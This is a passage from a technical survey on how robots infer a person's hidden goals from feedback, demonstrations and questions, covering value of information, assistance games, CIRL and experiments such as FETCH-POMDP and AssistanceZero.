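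Losey and O'Malley tested this robot with simulated teachers. It made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed every teacher used the same strategy, and it recovered from a wrong starting belief about which strategy was more common. The simulations assumed that each teacher's strategy stayed constant and didn't depend on the robot, which is doubtful given the evidence that people change how they praise.

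Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Robot Learning Simultaneously a Task and How to Interpret Human Instructions*, apply similar reasoning to signals the robot has never encountered. For each possible task, the robot works out what every signal would have to mean, then checks whether the meanings are consistent. Suppose a teacher says "ba" when the robot points at the fork and "du" when it points at the spoon or the glass. If the teacher wants the fork, "ba" means yes and "du" means no. If the teacher wants the spoon, "du" has to mean both yes, for the spoon, and no, for the glass. It therefore seems that a teacher who uses words consistently must want the fork.

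### What the signals can't settle

The glass matters a great deal in this example. With only a fork and a spoon on the table, the teacher could want the fork and say "ba" for yes, or want the spoon and say "ba" for no. The same problem arises with one unlabelled button:

| What the press means and what the teacher wants | Robot points at fork | Robot points at spoon | Robot points at glass |
|---|---|---|---|
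| Press means yes, wants the fork | Press | Silence | Silence |
| Press means no, wants the spoon | Press | Silence | Press |
| Press means no, wants the spoon or the glass | Press | Silence | Silence |

The robot can't distinguish the first two rows by pointing at the fork and the spoon, however often it does so. If it initially rated "press means yes, wants the fork" as nine times as likely as "press means no, wants the spoon", that ratio will be the same after a thousand presses. It can distinguish them immediately by pointing at the glass.

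In the third row, the robot again can't tell what the button means. If the teacher may want any set of objects, every set has an opposite that predicts the same presses with the button's meaning reversed, so pointing at more objects won't help. The robot can rule out the reversed meaning only if its list of tasks leaves out some of these opposites or if it has other evidence about the button.

Advise has the same symmetry. At C = 0.8, two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones make an action 94 per cent likely to be right. At C = 0.2, which describes a teacher who usually says the opposite of what they mean, two more "wrong" labels than "right" ones give the same 94 per cent. Cederborg and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by fixing C at 0.7. Silence is similarly ambiguous, because a punishment-focused teacher may say nothing after a right action and a reward-focused teacher may say nothing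 after a wrong one.

Watching what people do can replace some of the missing labels. In *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025), one agent sends a message about a goal and another moves towards it on a grid. An observer who can't see the goal or the starting point tries to decode the message. If the second agent moves right, right and up, the goal can't be at the far left or the bottom. Each further use of the same message narrows the possibilities. This works only if the agents choose their moves well. An agent that always moved away from its goal would lead the observer to the wrong meaning.

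*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows how general this dependence is. It describes a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. Even if the robot knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces that behaviour. In the Boltzmann rule, for example, β and Q appear only as a product, so someone with β = 3 who wants the fork behaves exactly like someone with β = −3 who wants to avoid it but reliably does the opposite of what would serve them.

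A preference for simple explanations penalises perverse descriptions like the second by only a small fixed amount. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates R and p. A program can compute the person's behaviour from any pair that fits it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the behaviour. The person might want nothing and act by reflex, might want exactly to perform every action they perform, or might want the opposite and always choose the worst option.

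They also argue that the pair people would accept as true is probably more complex, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes, and behaviour alone doesn't contain that information. The robot therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, such as "people who express regret have usually made a mistake".

The result depends on the robot allowing any planner, learning only from behaviour, and judging simplicity by program length. In a 2019 reply, Daniel Kokotajlo questioned the argument about complexity because similar reasoning would seem to stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the starting conditions. The shortest description of a person's behaviour might itself include their actual wants and habits. This is a fair objection to the claim that the true pair is more complex, but it doesn't remove the exact ties, such as the one between β = 3 and β = −3, where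 simplicity barely favours either side.

Most practical systems avoid the problem by rejecting the first premise. SABL assumes that teachers are right more often than wrong, and a Boltzmann model normally assumes that β is positive. These assumptions are mild when the person is laying a table. They help less when a person is consistently mistaken in some situations and sensible in others, because the robot then has to tell the two kinds of situation apart.

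Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn such patterns from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They had to either assume that the simulated person was close to rational or tell the robot what the person wanted in some tasks. Learning the person's biases could then work better than assuming the wrong ones. But it required a flexible planner that was less accurate than an exact one, which cancelled part of the gain.

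## Choosing actions while the task is uncertain

A robot that doesn't know whether the teacher wants the fork or the spoon can ask, or pick up the fork and watch how the teacher reacts. It can also wait in case the teacher says something, or lay the plates if the teacher wants those on the table either way. Woodward and Wood's robot chose among such actions by how much they would reduce its uncertainty over the next 2.5 seconds. A POMDP can instead penalize mistakes, questions and delays, so that the robot chooses the action with the lowest expected total penalty.

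### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better the robot expects to do if it makes an observation before acting than if it acts now:

VOI = Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ U(a | o) − maxₐ U(a)

U(a) is the expected utility of action a under the robot's current belief, and U(a | o) is its expected utility after the robot observes o. By the robot's own calculation, the value of an observation can't be negative, because the robot could always ignore it. A question is worth asking if its value is greater than the utility lost by asking it.

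Suppose the robot is unsure about a napkin and a glass. The teacher may want a red napkin or a white one, and the penalty for choosing the wrong colour is 0.1. The glass is probably cool, but it may still be hot from the dishwasher, and the penalty for getting this wrong is 10.

| What the robot doesn't know | Belief | Entropy | Cost of a mistake | Expected loss without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
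| Colour of the napkin | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Whether the glass is hot | 90/10 | 0.47 bits | 10 | 1.0 |

A robot designed to reduce entropy asks about the napkin, while one designed to reduce the penalty for mistakes asks about the glass. If each question carries a penalty of 0.2, the second robot will guess the napkin's colour without asking.

The entropy rule also rewards information that can't change what the robot does. Suppose the robot's heat sensor is right 85 per cent of the time. A "hot" reading raises the probability that the glass is hot from 10 to 39 per cent, so the robot would still treat it as cool. The reading lowers entropy by 0.15 bits on average but is worth nothing. If the sensor is right 95 per cent of the time, a "hot" reading raises the probability to 68 per cent and changes the robot's decision. The reading is then worth 0.5.

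The value of an answer also depends on the robot's other options. If the robot can wear an oven glove, and the only drawback is a loss of 0.3 in wasted time when the glass is cool, then always wearing the glove has an expected loss of 0.27. Asking about the glass is then worth at most 0.27, down from 1.0.

The drawback of the cost rule is that a designer has to decide how bad a burn is compared with a red napkin. If the designer set the cost of a burn at 0.4, the robot would give more weight to the napkin than to the burn. The choice of rule matters less when all mistakes are about equally bad and the robot has to get every detail right, as in the three-ball experiment.

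### Looking further ahead

The value of a single observation leaves out anything else the robot could learn before it commits itself. A POMDP includes this by looking ahead, as Woodward and Wood's robot did, but it uses the expected reward for each action instead of negative entropy. Asking a question is then an ordinary action with a small negative reward, and its only benefit is that it improves later decisions.

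In the glass example, suppose the teacher always answers correctly, and the sensor is right 95 per cent of the time but carries a penalty of 0.1 per use. The robot could also wait, for a penalty of 0.15, with a 60 per cent chance that the teacher will mention the glass unprompted. If the teacher says nothing, the robot can still ask.

| First action | Cost of the action | Expected cost afterwards | Total |
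|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the glass as cool | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wait | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Ask the teacher | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Use the sensor | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The best plan is to use the sensor, then ask the teacher only if it reads "hot", which happens 14 per cent of the time. A robot that looked only one step ahead would ask the teacher straight away, because it would assume that it had to act on the sensor's reading, which makes the total penalty for using the sensor 0.60.

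### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) applies this reasoning to a robot or computer program that helps someone without being told their goal. In its model, a hidden-goal MDP, the person chooses a goal from a fixed list and keeps it until the end. The assistant can see the world and everything the person does, and the two take turns.

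Updating the belief is easy because only one variable is hidden and it never changes, but choosing the best action is hard. Fern and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. This holds even if every action has a predictable result, because the person is still unpredictable. But the proof relies on a person whose actions reveal practically nothing about their goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological, since someone who walks towards the cutlery drawer has already revealed a good deal about their goal.

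They get a much better result for a restricted kind of help. Before each of the person's steps, the assistant makes one offer, such as opening a door. The person accepts the offer if it suits their goal and otherwise carries on with no penalty. A simple assistant discards the goals that the person's actions have ruled out, then makes the offer that suits the largest share of the remaining goals, weighted by their initial probabilities. Every refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability. With 24 equally likely goals, this assistant can make at most four wrong offers, however long the task takes. In general, the expected number of wrong offers is no greater than the entropy of the initial belief.

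The guarantee assumes that people always accept suitable help and that unsuitable help does no harm. Neither assumption is certain to hold in a real kitchen. Some people who tested the system kept to a fixed route whatever the assistant did.

### Shortcuts

For the general problem, Fern and colleagues use a shortcut called QMDP. It works out how good each action would be if the goal were known, then averages over the goals:

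score(a) = Σ_g P(g) · Q_g(s, a)

Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then helping with goal g as well as possible. The assistant therefore acts as if it will learn the goal immediately after its next action, which makes asking a question seem useless. With the hot glass, it waits a moment rather than take the 0.2 penalty for asking. If the teacher says nothing, it repeats the calculation and keeps waiting.

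QMDP is still more careful than picking a probable goal and pursuing it. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares QMDP with an assistant that picks a goal at random, weighted by its belief, in puzzles about doors, keys and gems. When the quickest route to the most likely goal would have made another goal impossible, QMDP kept both within reach, and the random choice was less safe. But in a puzzle where the inferred probabilities were wrong, QMDP failed and the random choice sometimes helped.

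Fern and colleagues use two other methods in their experiments. A rollout estimates the value of an action by simulating how the person would finish the task alone afterwards. Sparse sampling looks several steps ahead but tries only a few of the possible responses at each step, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Twelve graduate students tested the assistant in a game where they fetched wood, food or gold from a grid of 49 squares. They had to open a door to enter each square, and the assistant could open one for them before each move.

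| Method | Tested with | Actions saved | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMDP with a fixed model of the user | People | 51% | 0.002 |
| QMDP with rollouts | People | 55% | 0.056 |
| QMDP with rollouts | Simulated users | 54% | 0.031 |
| Sparse sampling, three steps, two samples | Simulated users | 62% | 2.61 |

Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent of the actions, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent. The simple methods therefore provided most of the available benefit. Deeper search saved a further 8 percentage points but took 84 times as long. That gain may be overstated, because the simulated users followed the planner's model exactly.

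In a cooking game with eight recipes, rollouts saved people 64 per cent of their actions, and in simulation, searching deeper didn't significantly improve the results. However, Fern and colleagues didn't let the assistant pour ingredients into the bowl, because it couldn't undo pouring. This removed the actions for which a wrong guess would have done the most harm, and with them the best reason to look ahead. The assistant also couldn't ask questions in any of the experiments, though Fern and colleagues expected a small amount of lookahead to be enough to handle questions.

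### A robot that asks "this one?"

Researchers at Brown University built a robot that could ask questions when a person requested an item from a table by speaking and pointing, and then hand the item over. In *Social Feedback For Robotic Collaboration*, Wu (2016) tested an early version in simulation that also tracked what the person thought the robot was about to do. Whitney, Rosen and colleagues simplified this version in *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback* so that the robot could plan in real time. The state in their model, FETCH-POMDP, consists only of the item the person wants, which is hidden, and the last item the robot asked about.

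At each step the robot can pick up an item, wait, or hold its gripper over an item and ask "this one?". The reward is 10 for handing over the right item, −12.5 for the wrong one, −6 for asking a question and −1 for waiting. Whitney and colleagues based these values on how many seconds each action took, then adjusted them using simulations and a small pilot study.

These numbers determine when the robot asks, so nobody has to program in a threshold for asking. Suppose the robot has narrowed the choice to two items, and an answer would tell it which one is right. If it hands over the more likely item, which is right with probability p, its expected reward is 22.5p − 12.5. If it asks first, its reward is 10 − 6 = 4. It should therefore ask when p is below about 0.73. In Wu's version, the penalties were 50 for the wrong item and 4 for pointing, which raises the threshold to about 0.93.

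FETCH-POMDP uses sparse sampling, looking two steps ahead with ten samples at each step. It treats speech as a set of separate words. It assumes that pointing errors have a standard deviation of 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees.

Whitney and colleagues tested it on a Baxter robot with two bowls, two markers and two spoons. The items in each pair were identical, so a request for "the spoon" was ambiguous. For eight of the 16 participants, the items were close by and 45 centimetres apart, so the directions to neighbouring items differed by roughly 20 degrees. For the other eight, the items were over three metres away and 15 centimetres apart. The directions then differed by less than 3 degrees, which made pointing nearly useless for telling neighbouring items apart.

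Each person made 54 requests, 18 to each of three versions of the robot. The first never asked questions, the second always asked at least one and continued until it was 95 per cent sure, and the third used FETCH-POMDP. When the items were close together, FETCH-POMDP was right 11.1 percentage points more often than the robot that never asked, and about a second faster than the one that always asked. When the items were far apart, all three robots were right more than 97 per cent of the time, but FETCH-POMDP was 3.28 seconds faster than the robot that always asked. In Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017), Eric Rosen says that a question from a robot that is already certain "just takes up time".

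The differences are large enough to matter in practice, but the published p-values overstate how certain those differences are. For the 3.28-second difference, Whitney and colleagues report p = 3.6 × 10⁻²² from a signed-rank test. With one average for each of eight people, that test can't give a p-value below about 0.004, so they must have counted every request as a separate sample, even though requests from the same person are likely to resemble each other.

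Asking more questions did not make the robot more accurate. When the items were close together, the robot that always asked was slightly less accurate than FETCH-POMDP, though the difference was not significant. Whitney and colleagues noticed that the speech recogniser kept transcribing "yes" as "hand", so each extra question was another chance for a misunderstanding. The robot's model assumed that answers were 99 per cent reliable, and overestimating their reliability leads a robot to overestimate the value of asking.

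Later robots can ask more kinds of questions. If six items are equally likely, pointing at one of them to ask about it yields 0.65 bits of information on average, while asking about a colour that three of them share yields 1 bit. *Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation* (2022) describes a robot that asks about attributes such as colour and location before it points. The robot found the right object 92.69 per cent of the time with an average of 1.71 questions. It was more accurate and asked fewer questions than a version of FETCH-POMDP that could only point. *INVIGORATE* (2021) applies the same kind of planning to objects in a pile, looking at most three steps ahead to limit the number of questions. In *Mixed Reality as a Bidirectional Communication Interface for Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues had the robot ask its questions through a mixed-reality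 display.

A robot can also reduce confusion by talking to people. In Unhelkar and colleagues' sandwich-making kitchen, the robot could ask "Where are you going?", announce where it was going, or ask the person to make the next sandwich at a particular station. The task had 39,816 states, not counting what was in the person's mind, and the robot still planned in less than a second.

### Learning and helping as one process

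Many systems learn what a person wants in one phase and act on it in another. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2020) argue against this separation in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. In what they call reward learning, the robot first learns a reward model from feedback, then maximises the reward that model predicts. In assistance, the person is part of the robot's environment, the true reward is a hidden variable, and a single policy handles both learning and helping.

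A robot that acts while it is uncertain about the task can do things that a two-phase robot can't. It can start on work that is useful whatever the answer is, such as making pastry before learning which filling the person wants. It can also leave a question until the answer matters. Suppose the robot could ask ten questions about dinner, each with a penalty of 0.2, and only two of them will come up this evening. Asking all ten in advance gives a total penalty of 2.0, while asking only when necessary gives 0.4. The robot can also learn from what the person does while they work together, such as getting out the apples. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) argues similarly that an assistant that learns while giving advice can reduce its uncertainty where this matters for its decisions.

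A robot may also know that it will learn later what the person wants. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), the person reveals the whole reward function after a delay. Until then, the best policy trades off the reward the robot expects now against its ability to pursue other possible goals later. For example, a robot whose teacher has left the room might wash the pans but keep the leftover soup in case the teacher wants it.

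Woodward and colleagues had two neural networks, a principal and an assistant, play a game together, and the assistant learned and helped at the same time. When the principal lost points for moving, the assistant collected more of the reward than the principal did.

In theory, the combined approach can't do worse than asking everything first and acting afterwards, because that is one of the policies open to the robot. The robot will choose it if, say, the teacher is about to go out. But the guarantee holds only if the robot can solve the planning problem and its model of the person is right.

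A wrong model can cancel the benefit. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a robot helps someone who is still learning which options they like. If the robot assumed that they already knew and only made random mistakes, its help could leave them worse off than no help. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that a slightly wrong reward function can lead the robot to do direct harm. It proposes that the robot instead increase the person's influence over what happens next, which doesn't require guessing their goal. Separating learning from acting also lets people inspect what the robot has learned before it acts on it, which they can't do when the robot learns as it goes.

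### Building houses in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) address both difficulties in a much larger problem. Earlier studies of assistance games, in which a person and a robot share an objective that only the person knows, used around ten possible goals or fewer. Here, a person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks with ten types of block, counting air, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct change to a block earns the team a point and each wrong one loses a point, so the assistant should place a block only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the block is correct.

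No computer could store a probability for each possible house. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the type of block at each position from everything that has happened so far. This requires 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities, which are enough to calculate the expected points for any block because the score is a sum over blocks. When the person places the first block of a stone wall, the network can revise its predictions for the rest of the wall.

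Once the human's behaviour is fixed, finding the best assistant means solving a POMDP, which Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues with showing. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts the assistant's behaviour according to the points it earns. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best version built only 7 per cent of the house.

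Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by simulating possible continuations. In each simulation, the assistant picks an action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, samples the person's response from a neural network's prediction, and uses the predicted house to estimate the points. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't considered before, where the network estimates how many points the rest of the game will bring. After many simulations, the assistant favours the action it has tried most often. The network is trained to imitate the results of this search and to predict the person's actions and the real house, which the simulator provides during training.

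With a simulated person, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158. It did equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched the search off after training, so it needed that heavy computation only during training. Fern and colleagues' assistant, by contrast, has to search while the user waits.

The assistant also needed a simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a human builder, using 18 recorded sessions with five people. The table gives one or two examples of each kind of model. Cross entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions, so lower is better.

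| Model of the builder | Cross entropy | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recorded people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The PPO builder, which approximates the Boltzmann-rational person usually assumed in this field, predicted people worst and built much too fast. The pure imitator built too slowly because its small errors accumulated. The builder that combined imitation with search predicted people almost as accurately as the pure imitator and built at a realistic speed. Assistants that trained with the two reward-maximising builders did worst when paired with the other models.

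Sixteen people then each built one house five times. The first time was for practice. After that they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated an expert, and with a human expert, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants particularly liked how it responded to corrections. If they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the other misplaced ones itself.

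This is good evidence that a robot can plan with an enormous number of possible tasks, but weaker evidence that assistance games are better than other ways of training an assistant. The imitating assistant had only about nine sessions of the expert's work to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation as much as necessary. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to replace reinforcement learning from human feedback in language models, but they didn't test it here because it was hard to apply to this game. The builders could see a transparent outline of the finished house, so they always knew exactly what they wanted. The assistant couldn't ask them about it in words, and had to learn everything from the blocks.

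Fern and colleagues assume that the assistant can see the whole world and that only the goal is hidden, as do Laidlaw and colleagues. *NOPA* (2023), which describes a helper for household tasks, notes that this assumption is common. It fails in *LEGS-POMDP* (2026), where the robot has to use the person's words and gestures to search for an object it can't yet see.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) returns to a small problem, in which a person and a robot build one of two Tetris shapes from blocks, to examine how the robot should interpret each move. A person who knows that the robot draws conclusions from each block may take this into account when placing it.

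## Teachers who take the robot's beliefs into account

People often behave differently when they know somebody is learning from them. A cook making chicken for dinner works efficiently, but a cook showing a beginner how to make it might take care to wash their hands where the beginner can see. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to distinguish doing a task from showing it. A robot that mistakes showing for doing could conclude that the cook likes washing their hands.

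### Showing and doing

Ho and colleagues model someone who is doing a task as making a Boltzmann choice among the ways to do it. Someone who is showing the task considers what an observer would conclude from each demonstration:

P(demonstration | task) ∝ P(task | demonstration)^α

The term on the right is the belief of an observer who assumes the person is only doing the task. The parameter α sets how strongly the teacher prefers informative demonstrations, and at α = 0 the teacher chooses at random.

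Suppose a teacher wants the fork next to the plate, but the robot thinks it may belong next to the glass. The teacher can start by moving the fork left or straight ahead, which are equally good ways to reach the plate. Someone heading for the glass would start left 40 per cent of the time and straight ahead 10 per cent. An observer would therefore be 56 per cent sure of the plate after a move left and 83 per cent sure after a move straight ahead. A teacher who is only doing the task picks each move half the time. One who is showing it goes straight ahead 60 per cent of the time at α = 1 and 88 per cent at α = 5.

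Ho and colleagues tested this online with 59 people, who moved across a grid with three possible goals. The first group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The second group's bonus depended on how well a partner would do after watching their routes. For two of the goals, some routes made the destination clearer than others. The second group took these routes 1.82 times out of three on average, compared with 1.05 for the first group. The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but the second group swerved more often than the first on the way to it.

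A second experiment with 58 people used coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty for stepping on it, so there were eight possible sets of rules. People doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing it went out of their way to cross several safe colours, and sometimes walked in loops over them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. The two groups still earned about the same number of points from their own moves.

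Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded routes to a standard learning algorithm, which assumes that people are only doing the task. It still learned the value of the tiles more accurately from the people who were showing. A robot can therefore benefit from teaching without modelling it. But the participants thought they were teaching another person, so the experiments don't show whether people would make the same effort for a robot.

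### Models inside models

An ordinary POMDP treats the teacher as part of the robot's surroundings. An interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) instead includes a model of the teacher in the robot's state, and the modelled teacher can have beliefs and plans. This model may also include the teacher's model of the robot, which may in turn include a model of the teacher. The nesting has to stop, so the innermost model is a simpler one, such as an ordinary POMDP.

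Woodward and Wood proposed using I-POMDPs for teaching in their companion paper to the three-ball experiment. Their robot would track what the teacher wants, what the teacher believes about the world and what the teacher thinks the robot believes. When these beliefs were inconsistent, the robot would sometimes benefit from speaking up. They expected three kinds of exchange, shown here with examples from setting a table.

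| Exchange | What has gone wrong | What the robot might say |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The teacher is explaining something the robot already knows | "I know about the fork, but where does the spoon go?" |
| Clarification | The robot may have misread the teacher | "I thought you pointed at the spoon. Did you mean the fork?" |
| Correction | The teacher has misread the robot | "I was asking which fork you wanted, and you told me where it goes." |

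Nobody would have to program these exchanges individually, because the robot would choose them whenever they had the highest expected utility. Woodward and Wood expected smaller gestures to appear in the same way. For example, a robot might glance at the teacher occasionally so that the teacher doesn't stop to check whether the robot is still paying attention. It could also work out how long to keep pointing at something, since pointing for longer takes more time but makes it more certain that the teacher has looked.

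The computation grows exponentially with both the depth of nesting and the number of steps the robot looks ahead. With four actions, the five-step search in the three-ball problem had 32,768 paths. If the robot had to run another search of the same size on each path to predict the teacher, it would have about a billion paths to evaluate. A further level of nesting would bring the total to 35 trillion. Woodward and Wood hoped to reduce this by sampling only some of the possibilities, but they knew of no effective way to sample the branching actions and observations over future steps.

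Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. Its best evidence is earlier work in which I-POMDPs produced similar exchanges between simple cooperating agents. The paper also leaves open how deep the nesting should go, although this largely determines whether a robot could run the model.

### Assistance games

The nesting is unnecessary if the robot and the person follow a plan that is best for both of them together. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game of this kind, now usually called an assistance game. It is an MDP with two players. Its reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) scores the person's action aᴴ and the robot's action aᴿ in state s when the task is θ.

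Only the person learns θ at the start. After that, both the person and the robot can see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. Neither is rewarded directly for teaching or learning, but a better-informed robot earns more reward for both, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. The person's incentive to teach is the main difference from Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model, in which the person is part of the environment and has no such incentive.

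Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to them and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If they ignored the robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would then conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot concludes that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This loses the person 0.02 but raises the team's total by about 4. In the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Someone working alone would have a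 reason to make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best joint plan amounts to solving a POMDP. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see but doesn't know the task. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich, and chop tomatoes if you want soup". The person applies the rule to the task they have in mind, and the coordinator learns something about that task from their action. The hidden state consists only of the world and the task, so there is no infinite chain of beliefs to represent. The robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about the task.

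This works only if the two players can coordinate perfectly before the person finds out what the task is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan, although they think it might help in training people to be better teachers. They leave open how a real person and a robot, choosing independently, would arrive at compatible plans.

The coordinator also has many rules to choose from. With three options for the person and six possible recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules, and combining each with three possible robot actions gives 2,187 choices at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut these choices to three in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method works backwards from the end of the game, so at each step it already has the robot's response to everything the person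 might do. It can then compute what the person would choose for each recipe and ignore all the other rules.

In a simulated cooking game with three recipes, the new method reduced the computing time from about 395 seconds to 0.11. With more recipes the older method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. It finds the best plan when the person is perfectly rational, and it can also handle people who make mistakes, as long as their choices depend on how good each option is. But these games are far smaller than the Minecraft house-building tasks in AssistanceZero, where the planner used a learned model of the person.

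### Saying more than the action does

If someone says "I ate some of the biscuits", a listener usually infers that the speaker didn't eat them all, because otherwise the speaker would have said so. Linguists call this kind of interpretation pragmatic. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to actions. A pedagogic person chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. A pragmatic robot assumes this when it interprets the actions, whereas a literal robot assumes that the person is only doing the task.

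Fisac and colleagues give the pedagogic person a Boltzmann rule:

P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

This differs from the usual rule because the value Q depends on b, the robot's belief. Chopping tomatoes is more valuable to a person who wants soup if it will convince the robot that they want soup. But how much it convinces the robot depends on how likely people with each task are to chop tomatoes, which in turn depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues therefore solve for the person's choices and the robot's interpretation together, working backwards from the end of the task. The person in their model can compute the robot's belief or infer it from the robot's behaviour, and the randomness in the Boltzmann rule accounts for any errors.

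The method was tested on simulated people cooking one of four recipes with a robot. The table gives the proportion of meals that came out right.

| How rational the person is | Literal robot, person who acts alone | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The difference is largest when people are fairly reliable but not perfect. At β = 1 they make so many mistakes that neither approach works well. But the comparison changes both the person and the robot, so it doesn't show how a pragmatic robot would do with someone who isn't trying to teach.

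Pedagogic people in these games sometimes wait on purpose. In Malik and colleagues' cooking game, someone who wants soup starts with tomatoes, the one ingredient that a sandwich doesn't need, while someone who wants a sandwich waits one turn. Waiting would waste time if the person were cooking alone, but adding meat or bread might leave the robot unsure, since both recipes use them. The robot knows that a person who wanted soup would have picked tomatoes, so it starts on the sandwich.

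A person who waited because they were reading a message would mislead this robot. Malik and colleagues also simulated robots working with people who acted as if they were alone. The person and robot cooked the right recipe about 70 per cent of the time if the person was otherwise rational, and about 40 per cent if not. They succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when the person taught the robot. A very preliminary pilot study suggested that real people teach this way when they collaborate with a robot.

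The two players also have to use the same convention for what each signal means. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Matching the colours works, and so does swapping them if both players do it. If only one of them swaps the colours, the robot will bring the wrong object every time. People often settle on the more obvious convention without discussing it, and a robot would need to predict which one they will find obvious.

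### One round of reasoning

Solving the whole game for a person and a robot who reason about each other is usually too slow while the person waits. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, published in July 2026, Lazarski and Fisac look for games in which one round of this reasoning is enough. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two Tetris shapes and have put one block on top of another. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one more on top and one at the side. The person places the next block and the robot places the last one.

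Suppose the robot assumes that the person is acting alone and never makes a mistake. Someone who wants the low shape has to put their block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can put it at the side or on top, since the shape needs both, and so does each half the time. If the robot's initial belief in the low shape is b, its belief after seeing a block at the side is:

b / (b + ½ · (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

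An initial belief of 0.25 can therefore rise only to 0.4. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts the last block on top. If the person had started with a block on top, the robot would have ruled out the low shape. The person therefore cannot get the low shape built, and the same is true whenever b is below one third. Making the person more rational doesn't help, because one move is perfectly good for both shapes.

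Lazarski and Fisac call this robot incorrigible, meaning that the person's actions can't redirect it in time. Whether it would let someone switch it off is a broader question, which the off-switch game addresses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already found a related effect in simulations, where the robot was easiest to teach when it expected the person to make some mistakes. If it expected perfection, many different tasks led to the same behaviour, and the teacher couldn't tell it which one they wanted.

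Lazarski and Fisac break the tie by imagining a person who knows how the literal robot responds. They assume that the literal robot itself makes a Boltzmann choice. At an initial belief of 0.25 and a robot rationality parameter of 1, this robot follows a block at the side with another at the side 40 per cent of the time. It follows a block on top with another on top 12 per cent of the time. The team gets 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one, so the person can expect these totals:

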